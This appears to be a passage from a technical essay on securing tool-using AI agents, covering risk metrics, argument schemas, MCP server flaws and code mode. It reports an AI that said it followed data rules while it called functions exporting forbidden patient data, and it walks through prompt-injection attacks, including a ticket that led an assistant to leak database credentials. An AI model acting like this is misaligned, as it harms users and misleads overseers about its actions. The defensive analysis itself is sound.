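Manadhata and Wing recognized this problem and described a system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and another with a single entry point whose ratio is 999. The first has the larger measurement, though most people would think it safer. They did not expect such cases in practice because they meant the metric for similar systems, such as two mail servers or two versions of one program. A shell and a set of narrow functions are not similar, even when they do the same job, so a comparison between them should report the highest single score as well as the sum.

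Adding up the weights of individual tools also gives a misleading total when tools interact. Adding `refund_order` to an agent that can already issue refunds through `bash` raises the total by 0.5, though the agent can do almost nothing new. A total that is too low is more dangerous. A tool that reads customer records has a weight of 0 on Iyer and Babu's scale, but adding it to an agent that can send e-mail lets the agent leak those records. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that labels on individual tools miss such combinations. In 2007, *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, by Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, had already proposed calling a combination of two systems safe only if its measurement does not exceed the sum of their separate measurements, but left open when that condition holds.

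### Likelihood, reach and reversibility

A single score for an agent combines how likely the agent is to be misled, what it can then reach, and how much of the damage someone can undo. A developer can change each of these separately. A better-trained model is harder to mislead but has the same permissions. Replacing `pay_refund` with `refund_order` reduces what the agent can reach, even if the model is just as easy to mislead. Delaying each payment by a day helps the shop recover money but doesn't change how easily the agent is misled or what it can reach.

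*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts a formula from banking, where the expected loss on a loan is the chance of default times the amount owed times the share that the bank will not recover. For the shop's agent, a simple version is

L = p × V × (1 − r)

where L is the expected loss from one hostile e-mail, p the probability that the e-mail makes the agent carry out a harmful action, V the value that the action puts at risk, and r the share of V that the shop can recover. Suppose that `pay_refund` is fairly easy to hijack and `bash` is not. The figures are invented.

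| | `pay_refund` | `bash` |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful action (p) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Value at risk (V) | €500 | €200,000 |
| Share recovered (r) | 50% | 10% |
| Expected loss per hostile e-mail (L) | €12.50 | €180 |

Attackers succeed against the shell one-fiftieth as often, but the expected loss from the shell is more than fourteen times as large. Comparing only attack success rates would make the shell look safer.

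Each of the inputs needs care. The probability depends on how long the agent works. If every step carries the same independent chance h of a harmful action, then over T steps

p = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 0.1%, the probability is about 1% for a ten-step task and 39% for a 500-step task. An agent that works longer unsupervised is therefore at greater risk, even if its tools stay the same.

The €500 limit in the example applies to one call, and a misled agent could call `pay_refund` twenty times. The value at risk, V, is therefore €500 only if the harness also limits the total. The €200,000 for the shell may be too high, because few attackers find and use everything that an account can reach. The banking-style model accounts for this with a conversion factor, an estimate of how much of an agent's dormant access an attacker would use. If attackers used only a tenth, the shell's expected loss would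 be €18, still more than that of `pay_refund`.

To recover from an attack, the shop must notice the damage and be able to repair it. If employees spot two-thirds of false refunds in time and can stop three-quarters of those, the shop recovers half the money, as in the table. *POLAR* (2026) grades actions by how far someone can undo them. In the shop, an employee can fully undo a wrong price by entering the old one again. A bank transfer may be reversible only until a deadline. An employee can make up for a cancelled subscription by offering a new one, at some cost. Nobody can restore a deleted file that has no backup or recall an e-mail that a stranger has read, so *POLAR* assigns no recovery value to either, nor to the transfer once the deadline has passed.

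The same tool can have several of these kinds of effects. With good backups, the shop could restore most of what an attacker deletes through `bash`, but backups wouldn't help with customer records the attacker has copied.

Security tests mostly measure likelihood. Dehghantanha proposes an Unsafe Action Rate, the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a stated policy:

UAR = (scenarios with a violation) / (all scenarios)

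A wrong refund of €5 and the theft of the whole customer list each count as one violation. The set also includes harmless scenarios, and adding more of them will usually lower the rate. Another of the survey's measures, Privilege-Escalation Distance, is the number of steps on the shortest path from untrusted text to a privileged action. In the shop, the path runs from the e-mail to the model to the tool, so the distance is the same for `refund_order` and `bash`.

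Two further measures come closer to measuring the size of a loss. Cost-Exploit Susceptibility is the expected bill for computing, storage and service calls that an attacker can run up over a fixed period. Time-to-Contain is how long an incident lasts before someone or something stops it. Faster containment limits the damage, but Time-to-Contain does not measure how much damage remains afterwards.

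*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested whether a success rate can hide changes in severity. It used AgentDojo, a simulated office with e-mail, calendar and files, and graded each run by the worst action the agent took for the attacker. The scale runs from no harm (0), through reversible and irreversible damage to the user's own data, to effects on other people (4), granting access (5) and a chain of increasingly severe actions (6). With GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, one defence that marked off untrusted text with special delimiters reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 40%. However, the number of runs at the two highest levels rose from one to three, out of 50 in each condition.

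A difference of two runs could be chance, so the experiment does not show that the defence makes attacks worse. A separate test gives clearer evidence that the success rate can miss harm. When a filter removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending e-mail, the measured attack success rate fell from 40% of runs to zero. In one run, however, the agent passed on the information by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an e-mail, so it counted this run as a successful defence. The three newer models in the study took no harmful action even without a defence, so these results describe a weak model facing a well-known attack.

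### What scores based on guessed weights can show

All these scores depend on numbers that someone has to make up. Manadhata and Wing concede that choosing the values is "subjective" and cannot be automated. The probability that an agent will be misled is even harder to estimate than the damage. Harmful actions are rare in the records, and attackers change their methods once a defence works, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones.

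Manadhata and colleagues tested how much the guesses matter by scoring two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, with different gaps between the values for successive levels of privilege and access. With a small gap between privilege levels and a large one between access levels, ProFTPD scored 350 and Wu-FTPD 445. With a large gap between privilege levels and a moderate one between access levels, ProFTPD scored higher, at 1,785 to Wu-FTPD's 1,672. The two servers had almost the same number of entry and exit points (107 and 109), so the choice of values determined which scored higher. For the mail servers, where Courier had far more entry and exit points than Cyrus, almost every choice of values gave the same ranking.

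Some evidence supports this choice of attributes. In a survey of 20 system administrators, most agreed that a method's privilege indicates its damage potential and that access rights indicate an attacker's effort, but the results for protocols and data types were inconclusive. The attributes also correlated as expected with the severity ratings in 110 Microsoft security bulletins. Neither study checked whether servers with higher scores suffered more attacks.

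The same sensitivity test works for agents. In the refund table, `refund_order` has the lowest score under any weights that rise with reach, so the shop can rely on that result. Small changes to the weights reverse the order of `run_program` and `shop_api`, so the shop needs to look more closely at what each can do before choosing between them.

Two attack surfaces can sometimes be compared without weighting their parts. Manadhata and Wing prove that if two systems are identical except that one has at least one additional entry point, exit point, channel or data item, then every attack possible on the smaller system is also possible on the larger, and the larger allows further attacks. A developer who adds a tool to an agent can therefore conclude that the attack surface has grown, even without estimating by how much. The theorem doesn't cover how likely the attacks are, so an added tool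 could still reduce the expected loss if the agent used it in place of a riskier one.

A harness can also use rough scores to select which calls need attention. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the estimated probability that a proposed call is wrong by the estimated consequence, and uses the result to determine whether to run the call, check it first, try it in a sandbox, ask the user or refuse. The estimates don't have to be exact, as long as they usually rank a customer-wide export above a single refund.

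When the probability of a successful attack through a tool is unknown, a developer can calculate how low it must be for the expected loss to be no higher than another tool's. With the values in the loss table, a successful attack through `bash` costs the shop €180,000 after recovery. The expected loss from `bash` is no higher than the €12.50 from `pay_refund` only if at most about one hostile e-mail in 14,400 succeeds. The shop may not know the true rate, but it can judge whether its tests include enough attempts to show that the rate is that low.

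## Narrow functions, free text and query languages as arguments

An attacker who misleads a model can choose a tool's arguments, even if the developer selected the tool carefully. What the attacker can do with the tool depends on which values each argument accepts and how the tool's code uses them.

### What a schema checks

The schema for the shop's `pay_refund` tool might define its arguments like this:

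```json
{
  "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4,6}$"},
  "amount":   {"type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 500},
  "payee":    {"type": "string", "maxLength": 34}
}
```

If the schema also requires all three arguments and permits no others, validation rejects a call with no order number, an amount of €5,000 or an extra argument named `currency`. The pattern rejects an order number that contains letters. The 34-character limit matches the longest international bank account number, so the schema accepts every such number, including the attacker's.

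As in the weather example, a valid call can still be the wrong one. The shop needs to know whether order 1042 exists, whether it has already refunded that order, and whether the payee is the customer who complained, none of which it can tell from the arguments.

A harness can close part of the gap by generating a new schema for each task. When the agent opens the complaint about order 1042, the harness could look up the card used for the order and offer `pay_refund` with that card as the only permitted payee. The schema would then enforce the right payee, but ordinary code would have to find that card first.

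The server has to validate calls even if the harness or the model's developer already does. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from the security-testing software maker PortSwigger, describes an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any client that can send them, not only AI assistants. A server might leave a tool off the list it shows some users but still run it when one of them calls it by name.

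### From fixed values to query languages

A tool's arguments can leave the model almost no choice or let it write a whole command. The table lists six kinds of argument, roughly in order of increasing freedom.

| Kind of argument | Example in the shop | What a misled model can choose | What ordinary code can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value fixed by the server | The payee of `refund_order` | Nothing | No check needed |
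| Choice from a list | `reason`: "damaged", "late" or "lost" | A wrong reason | The list |
| Identifier | `order_id` | Any order that the login covers | Whether the order belongs to this customer |
| Free text | `message` to the customer | Any words, including data from the context | Length, and patterns such as card numbers |
| File path or web address | `photo_url`, a picture of the damage | Any file or site that the server can reach | The folder or site, after resolving the address |
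| Query language | `sql` | Any operation that the database role permits | The rights of that role |

When the server fixes a value, the tool's schema doesn't need an argument for it. Supabase, which hosts databases for app developers, offers an MCP server with tools that take a project identifier. If a developer instead names one project in the server's address, the server can access only that project, and the tools no longer need the identifier.

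Even a short identifier may give access to a lot of data. If `get_order` runs under an account that can read every customer's orders, an attacker can open another customer's order by changing one digit of the order number.

Arguments also differ in how much information an attacker can extract through them. If an argument can take N values and the attacker sees which one the model chose, each call can leak up to log₂ N bits. A 16-digit card number is one of 10¹⁶ possibilities, or about 53 bits. Leaking it would take 34 calls if the argument is one of three reasons, and four calls if it is one of 10,000 order numbers. A single 500-character message can hold 31 card numbers. Limiting the number of calls therefore helps against leaks through lists and identifiers but does little against leaks through free text.

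The ranking in the table is approximate. Free text does little harm in a field that nobody reads, but text in an order's notes may later enter another agent's context, which gives the attacker a second chance to plant instructions.

File paths and web addresses need a different kind of check because their text doesn't always show where they lead. The path `receipts/../keys.txt` starts with a permitted folder, but the two dots lead back out of it. A web address may point to an internal system that the shop's server can reach but outsiders can't. The code must work out where the path or address leads before comparing it with what the shop permits.

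When a tool takes a query language as an argument, the model writes the operation, the choice of records and the conditions in one string. SQL, the standard language for databases, can read a table, combine it with others, change it or delete it. Parameterised queries do not protect an `sql` argument, because the model writes the command itself.

### Within-tool hijacking

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. The agent has to read the bill and call a payment tool. A message from another source contains an instruction to pay a different account. If the agent obeys, it calls the right tool with the right amount, and only the recipient is wrong. A harness that checks only the tool's name would let the payment through.

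To see how often an attack can work this way, the researchers sorted the test cases in AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Owiredu-Ashley also used. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In 524 of the 629 cases, the attacker needed at least one tool that the user's task did not. In 85, the attacker could succeed using only the tools the task already required, with different arguments. The other 20 fitted neither group. These within-tool attacks were more common in banking (42 of 144 cases) than in work with e-mail, calendars and files (18 of 240).

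Hiding every tool that a task does not need can therefore stop most of these attacks, but not the 85 that use only tools the task needs. The researchers found that such a defence blocked many attacks that needed extra tools but was noticeably weaker against within-tool hijacking.

#### Tying an argument to its source

The harness can catch the wrong recipient only if it tracks where the address came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's actions, explains that an ordinary log may show that the agent fetched a web page and later called an e-mail tool, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

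ToolFence, the system that Li, Cao and Xiao built, sets the permitted sources in advance. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate model receives the user's request and a trusted list of tools. It writes a set of permissions, each of which names a tool, the kind of effect it has, how often the agent may use it and where each argument may come from. An argument can have one of three kinds of source:

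- An *attested* value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A *derived* value must appear in the output of a named tool during the current session.
- A *free* value is one the model may choose, because it carries no authority.

In the bill example, the amount is attested, since the user wrote "$100", and the recipient is derived from the bill. When the agent proposes a payment, ordinary code checks it without consulting a model:

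allow = (right stage of the task) ∧ (right tool and effect) ∧ (arguments from permitted sources) ∧ (uses remaining > 0)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so every condition must hold. The payment to the attacker fails the third condition because the attacker's account does not appear in the bill. A second payment to the correct recipient fails the fourth because the permission covered one use.

If the initial permissions omit a step that the task turns out to need, another isolated model reviews the request and can grant an additional permission. Outside text can supply a value where a permission allows it, but cannot create a permission.

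The source check depends on how narrowly the permission defines the source. A permission that accepted any account number returned by the e-mail tool would accept one from an attacker's e-mail as well as one from the landlord's. Even a check that accepted only the account number on the bill would approve the wrong recipient if the attacker could edit the bill.

#### How much each limit contributed

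Li, Cao and Xiao tested four versions of a permission, adding one limit at a time. They collected calls that a small model, Qwen3-8B, proposed in AgentDojo's banking tasks, and added cases of their own. Their reported rates correspond to the following counts out of 84 unauthorised proposals.

| What the permission limits | Unauthorised proposals admitted | User tasks completed without an attack |
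|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 75 (89.3%) | 41.7% |
| Tool and argument sources | 71 (84.5%) | 40.6% |
| The same, plus the stage of the task | 38 (45.2%) | 41.7% |
| The same, plus the number of uses | 5 (6.0%) | 39.6% |

The 89% is the share of unauthorised proposals that a tool-only permission would let through, not the share of attacks that succeeded. It depends heavily on how the researchers built the set, because they added calls made at the wrong stage and repeats of calls already used up, and a permission that names only a tool cannot detect either. The last two limits stopped 66 of the 84 proposals, while the source check stopped four. All four versions admitted every legitimate proposal, and the full set of limits reduced task completion by about two percentage points.

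A separate experiment gives better evidence for the source check. On Agent Security Bench, which plants instructions in tool results and stored memory, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B with the full ToolFence system, compared with 24.0% when the argument checks were removed. The checks barely reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack, which was 44.3% with them and 45.0% without. Removing the option to grant further permissions cut completion to 35.8%.

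All five banking proposals that passed every limit came from one task. In that task, the user's own request gave the attacker's account as the new landlord's, so the value came from the most trusted source. The researchers regard this as an inherent limit of checking sources. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls an argument "trusted-but-unauthorized" when it comes from a trusted source but the user did not authorise it.

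PACT, a related system, depends on correctly identifying where each value came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) reports that PACT blocked every attack and completed every legitimate task in diagnostic tests where the researchers supplied the true origin of each value. In full AgentDojo runs, it still blocked every attack with the strongest models but no longer completed every task. The remaining difficulties were inferring where values came from and writing the rules for each tool.

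#### From 21.2% to zero

In the main AgentDojo test with Qwen3-max, a larger model, ToolFence lowered the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%. This rate is the share of attack runs that achieved the attacker's goal, averaged over six styles of planted instruction. It covers both within-tool hijacking and attacks that need extra tools.

Without an attack, adding ToolFence lowered the agent's completion rate on user tasks from 66.3% to 64.3%. Under attack, it raised the rate from 55.2% to 62.1%, because the agent could return to the user's task after the harness blocked a bad call. On a subset of 200 runs, the average time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

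Two other defences also reached zero with the same model. When there was no attack, the agent completed 43.1% of tasks with CaMeL, which runs the agent's plan in a restricted interpreter, and 61.2% with AttriGuard. ToolFence's advantage over them on this test was that the agent completed more tasks.

The zero comes from tests using fixed styles of attack that nobody had adapted to ToolFence. On AgentLAB, where an attack spreads its instructions across several records, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate with Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4% of runs. Some of these attacks made a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, which could lead the reviewing model to grant too broad a permission. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might resist more of the attacks even without a defence.

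The shop can protect the payee more simply with `refund_order` than with a source check. A source check is worth the added complexity when the agent must handle recipients that developers can't set in advance, as when it pays bills.

### A database tool that could run any query

In July 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated that a misled agent could use a query language to leak a database. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes how a developer connected Cursor, a programming assistant, to a database through Supabase's MCP server. One of the server's tools, `execute_sql`, takes a string of SQL and runs it.

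The database held a customer-support system's messages and, in a private table named `integration_tokens`, credentials for other services. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes three parties with different rights to the database. Customers could create only their own tickets and messages. Human support staff could read and answer tickets but not open the sensitive tables. The developer's assistant connected as `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security, the database rules that determine which records each role can see.

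The attack took four steps:

1. The attacker filed a support ticket. Its text told the assistant to read `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. The developer asked the assistant to list the latest tickets, and the assistant read the attacker's text.
3. The assistant queried the private table, which its role allowed.
4. It inserted the credentials into the ticket's messages, where the attacker could read them.

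Every query in this sequence was valid SQL that the role was allowed to run. The assistant acted as a confused deputy, because the attacker could write a ticket but not read the credentials, and the assistant could do both. A single MCP server provided the tools to read private data, bring in the attacker's text and send data out. Willison points out that attacks of this kind usually need several servers, one for each of these steps.

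Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that nobody had reported an actual leak of customer data through MCP. It also disputed that MCP bypasses row-level security, but acknowledged that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The demonstration's account and Supabase's are compatible, because the row-level security rules remained in force but did not apply to the role the assistant used.

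Several changes to the design would have affected the attack differently.

| Change | Effect on this attack | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap query results in a warning not to obey them | Makes success less likely | The model may still obey |
| Restrict the server to one project | None, because both tables were in the same project | The whole attack |
| Ask the developer to approve each call | Stops it if the developer reads the SQL and refuses | A tired developer may approve |
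| Run queries as a read-only user | Stops the assistant from writing to the ticket | Reading the credentials and leaking them through another tool |
| Use the support staff's role | Stops the assistant from reading the credentials | Leaking whatever support staff can see |
| Replace `execute_sql` with `list_tickets(status)` | Leaves no way to name the private table | Misleading the assistant about the tickets |
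| Connect only to invented test data | Leaves no real credentials to steal | Damage to the test system |

Supabase found that wrapping results in warnings and using another model to detect dangerous content reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its documentation already recommended read-only mode at the time of the demonstration, and Willison agrees that this mode would have removed the route back to the attacker. Even so, he considers the risk of a read-only connection enormous, and Supabase regards prompt injection as the main concern in that mode.

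Changing the role and replacing the tool both stop the assistant from reading the credentials. Changing the role still lets the developer use SQL to ask any question about data that support staff may see, while with `list_tickets` each new kind of question would need a programmer's help. Supabase said the improvements it was working on included a server that relies on a customer's existing permissions and row-level rules. Its main advice was to keep agents away from production data (the data of a live service) altogether.

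### Flaws in the code behind a tool

A narrow schema limits what the model can request, but a programming error can let a permitted string do something the designer did not intend. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes three critical flaws in `mcp-server-git`, Anthropic's server for git, a program that records versions of source code. Anthropic has since fixed them.

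One flaw was that `git_diff`, a tool for comparing versions, passed its arguments to a git command without adequate checks. Instead of a version name, an attacker could supply text beginning with `--output`, which git treats as an option. According to He and colleagues, an attacker could use this to run their own commands. Another flaw, called path traversal, affected the path to a repository, a folder of source code under git's control. A developer could restrict the server to one repository, but a path such as `../another-repo/.git` could lead outside it. In both cases the argument was a string, as the schema required.

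An attacker without direct access to the server could plant an instruction in a web page that leads the model to produce the dangerous argument. Such a flaw expands what the tool can be made to do without changing its schema.

He and colleagues searched the public register of software vulnerabilities for records up to February 2026. Of 119 results, 24 were confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP software. Many of the others concerned unrelated products that share the initials. The 24 included seven cases of command injection, five of path traversal and four in which an attacker could run code remotely. They attributed 18 of the 24 to insufficient input checking.

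Only 11 of the 24 flaws were in MCP servers, and the rest were in clients and shared software kits. All five cases of path traversal were in servers, but only two of the seven cases of command injection were. The sample shows what kinds of flaw people have found and reported, but not how common they are, because nobody registers a flaw that goes unnoticed or that a developer fixes quietly.

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran automated scanners on a more systematic sample of 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python, each with more than 100 stars (a mark of user approval) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The scanners flagged at least one weakness in 191 of them, or 86%. They flagged possible path traversal in 82 servers and missing authorisation checks in 154. SQL injection accounted for 6.7% of the 15,962 findings.

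A scanner flags suspicious patterns in code without showing that an attack would work. Some findings will be false alarms, and a missing login check may matter little in a server that only its owner can reach. The 86% is therefore an estimate of how many popular servers need a closer look, and the share that an attacker could exploit may be much lower. Both studies nevertheless found familiar errors in handling paths and commands in MCP software.

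The remedies are also familiar. He and colleagues recommend calling a library function with separate arguments instead of assembling a shell command, and resolving a path before checking whether it is in the permitted folder. They also advise running the server with few privileges, so that a flaw missed in review exposes less.

### Harmful requests posed as tool calls

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, suggests that models refuse harmful requests less often when the requests take the form of tool operations. A developer may therefore not be able to rely on the model to refuse when someone asks it to misuse a narrow function. The researchers wrote 1,040 matched pairs of prompts covering 13 categories of harm. One prompt in each pair stated a harmful request directly, and the other expressed the same intent as tool calls, often split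 into steps that each looked legitimate.

| Model | Refused the direct request | Refused the tool version | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% | 30.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% | 10.9 |

The last difference reflects rounding in the published rates. Because both prompts in a pair had the same purpose, the researchers could count how often a model refused one and accepted the other. For all three models, the differences were too large to be plausibly due to chance. The form of the request mattered most for harms that consist of actions, such as fraud and discrimination, where models complied with more than half of the tool versions. Refusals remained high for hate speech, which is harmful because of its wording, and a series of tool calls does not conceal that wording.

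These figures apply when the prompt had already set the model up as an agent. A language model judged the two versions of a request equivalent in nearly all cases. That leaves some doubt, because the judging model may also find it harder to recognise a request as harmful when it is split into routine operations. The study measured refusals, so it does not show how much damage the resulting calls would have done.

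The comparison was between conversation and tools, not between narrow functions and a shell, so it gives no reason to think that replacing `refund_order` with `bash` would make a model more cautious. The result is a reason not to rely on refusals to protect a narrow tool, but it does not measure how easily an outsider can hijack one, because the harmful requests came from the user and not from planted text.

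Other studies found effects in the same direction but of very different sizes. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. Giving them tools increased failures to refuse by about four percentage points, whether the instructions were short or detailed. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. Refusals fell when the researchers made tools available and fell further when they told the model to call them.

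A model can also refuse in words and act anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools from fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked them for data that the rules barred them from retrieving. One model replied that it had to follow data-protection protocols, but it had called the functions to query and export the forbidden data. In the pharmaceutical tests, the same query function could return a permitted summary of side effects or forbidden patient records, depending on a single argument.

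The mismatch occurred in all six models. The researchers recorded 219 cases even when the instructions told the models to verify that each action was authorised. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts and 20 forbidden actions, likewise found that refusal in text did not reliably carry over to tool calls. A test that checks only the model's final answer would count such cases as safe.

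Cartagena and Teixeira also added code that checked each call against fixed rules, blocked forbidden ones and removed personal data from results. All six models then revealed less private information in their answers. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the protection came from the code that stopped those calls.

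## Programs that call many tools at once

In ordinary function calling, the model reads the result of one call before it decides on the next. In code mode, the model writes a program that calls the tools, then reads only the program's final output. The shop's `run_program` tool works this way. Developers adopted code mode because it saves tokens and time. It also lets a misled model make hundreds of calls from a single decision. Some security researchers consider code mode much more exposed to attack than single calls, though the evidence for this added danger is weaker than the evidence for the savings.

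### From tool definitions to final output

Suppose a batch of lamps is faulty, and an employee asks the shop's agent to refund everyone who received one. The harness first turns each tool's schema into a typed stub, a declaration that shows a function's name, arguments and types without the code behind it:

```python
# An Order has: id, price, status, notes
def get_orders(batch: str) -> list[Order]: ...
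def refund_order(order_id: str) -> Receipt: ...
def send_email(to: str, text: str) -> None: ...
```

The model reads the stubs and writes a program:

```python
prices = []
for order in get_orders(batch="B-17"):
    if order.status == "delivered":
        refund_order(order.id)
        prices.append(order.price)
print(len(prices), "refunds, total", sum(prices))
```

The harness runs this program in a sandbox. Each time the program reaches `get_orders` or `refund_order`, it waits while the harness makes the real call and returns the result to the program. If 212 customers received a €60 lamp, the harness makes 213 calls, but the model reads only "212 refunds, total 12720". If the program fails, the model receives the error message and usually writes a corrected version.

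The saving comes mostly from text that the model no longer has to reread. Let b be the number of tokens in the instructions and tool definitions, and s the number that each call and its result add to the context. An agent that makes N calls one at a time sends the model N + 1 requests, with a total input of

(N + 1)b + sN(N + 1)/2

With b = 5,000, s = 1,000 and N = 20, the total is 315,000 tokens. Code mode takes two requests, for a total of 10,500 tokens if the program and its output take up 500. The gap is smaller if the calls don't depend on each other, because the model can then request all 20 in one response, for a total of 30,000. Providers also charge less for text they have recently processed, so code mode reduces the bill by a smaller proportion than the token count.

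### From CodeAct to commercial products

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced CodeAct, in which every action an agent takes is a piece of Python code. They compared it with tool calls written as JSON or plain text, using 17 models and 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, completed 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON.

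Code may have the advantage because models' training data contains a lot of it, because it can express loops and conditions that a single call can't, or both. To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues ran a simpler test in which each task needed only one call. Most models still did about as well with code as with the other formats, or better, so familiarity with code seems to help by itself. CodeAct's interpreter could also load existing Python packages. This lets an agent do much more than call a fixed set of tools, as a shell does.

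Cloudflare applied the idea to MCP in 2025. Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* describes software that fetches an MCP server's schemas and converts them into functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The model gets one tool, which runs the TypeScript program it writes, and the program can affect the outside world only through those functions. Varda and Pai argue that models handle code better than tool calls because their training data includes code from millions of real projects but only contrived examples of tool calls.

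In November 2025, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* presented a similar design in which each tool is a file. The agent lists a folder of servers and opens only the files it needs. In one example, an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from a document store into a customer database. The transcript passes through the model twice if the agent calls each tool directly, which could add 50,000 tokens, but stays in a variable if the agent writes code to do the copying. Anthropic estimated that loading only the necessary tool definitions could cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. It warned, however, that running generated code requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, which direct calls do not need.

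Later that month Anthropic released a version for developers. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a program that finds which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. It fetches more than 2,000 expense items, adds them up and prints only the two or three names. On complex research tasks, average token use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. The 98.7% reduction in the first example was much larger, but that example described a favourable case. OpenAI has since added a similar feature.

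### Two tools for a whole API

Cloudflare's `search()` and `execute()` tools cover about 2,500 operations, and each takes a single argument containing JavaScript code. According to Carey's *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare article, their definitions take up about 1,000 tokens, whereas a separate tool for each operation would need 1.17 million.

Carey describes a user who asks an agent to protect a website from floods of hostile traffic. The agent calls `search()` with a program that searches the API's machine-readable description for operations related to firewalls, then calls it again with a program that reads the details of one operation. It then calls `execute()` with a program that lists the website's existing rules, and again with one that reads their settings. This takes four tool calls, and the full API description never enters the model's context.

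Inside `execute()`, the program calls a general function, `cloudflare.request()`, with a method and a path. This gives the model as much freedom as the shop's `shop_api` does, and the model can also use loops. The refund program, by contrast, can move money only through `refund_order`.

A function as general as `cloudflare.request()` is limited mainly by the permissions it runs with. When a user connects an agent to the Cloudflare server, they select permissions, and the server issues a token restricted to that selection. If the user grants only the right to read firewall settings, a misled model can still write a program that tries to delete them, but the API will reject the request.

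### Keeping keys and the network out of the program

Cloudflare's sandbox gives an agent's program neither a secret key nor a network connection. An ordinary program uses both to reach an online service. If an agent's program did the same, an attacker could try to make it print the key or send it to another server. The sandbox runs each program in a fresh isolate, a small separate instance of a JavaScript engine that starts in milliseconds. The standard functions for opening connections raise an error by default.

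The program receives an object called a binding for each MCP server. Calls through the binding go to supervising software outside the sandbox, which adds the access token and forwards the request. Varda and Pai conclude that the model cannot write code that leaks the keys.

A binding resembles the capability that Hardy proposed for the confused compiler, since it both identifies a service and carries the right to use it. But the program can still misuse that right without access to the key, for example by passing the results of `get_orders` to `send_email`. Blocking the program's network access doesn't prevent this, because it can still send data out through the tools in the catalogue.

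Anthropic suggests hiding personal data in a similar way. The MCP client replaces e-mail addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model sees them, then restores the real values when the program passes them to another tool. The model can then import a customer list without reading it. To stop a program from sending the list to the wrong tool, a developer also needs rules about where each kind of data may go. Anthropic mentions such rules as a further use of the method.

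### How much code mode saves

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, compared four configurations on the same tasks. The agent called tools either one at a time or from a program, and it either had the full catalogue or used a router, a small model that picks the relevant tools in advance. The simulated workplace had 12 servers and 42 tools for jobs such as billing, chat and customer records. Rai ran three open-weight models on 119 task instances in each configuration and judged success by the final state of the simulated systems. The table gives the success rate and the average number of tokens per task.

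| Configuration | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | Nemotron-3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single calls | 85.7%; 26,602 | 86.6%; 16,779 | 36.1%; 74,608 |
| Single calls with router | 82.4%; 15,099 | 86.6%; 10,439 | 56.3%; 35,547 |
| Code mode | 99.2%; 4,362 | 89.1%; 5,112 | 55.5%; 7,553 |
| Code mode with router | 98.3%; 5,703 | 93.3%; 3,921 | 67.2%; 9,867 |

Without the router, code mode used 84% fewer tokens than single calls with Qwen, 70% fewer with Gemma and 90% fewer with Nemotron. The success rate rose by about 13 percentage points for Qwen and 19 for Nemotron. Gemma's gain of 2.5 points could be due to chance.

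Part of the saving came from the tool definitions, because agents in code mode searched for tools instead of loading all 42. The two configurations with a router largely remove this difference, because both start with only a few selected tools. Code mode still used 62% to 72% fewer tokens in these configurations, mostly because large results stayed in the sandbox. Rai expected a router to improve code mode as well, but the results did not confirm this, even after a second set of 119 instances.

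Rai had added hand-written notes to the stubs on what each function returns, such as a list or a record with certain fields. Without these notes, success in code mode fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron, both well below single calls. Qwen barely changed. A model that writes a program has to know the format of a result beforehand because it can't look at the result before writing the code that uses it, as it could with single calls.

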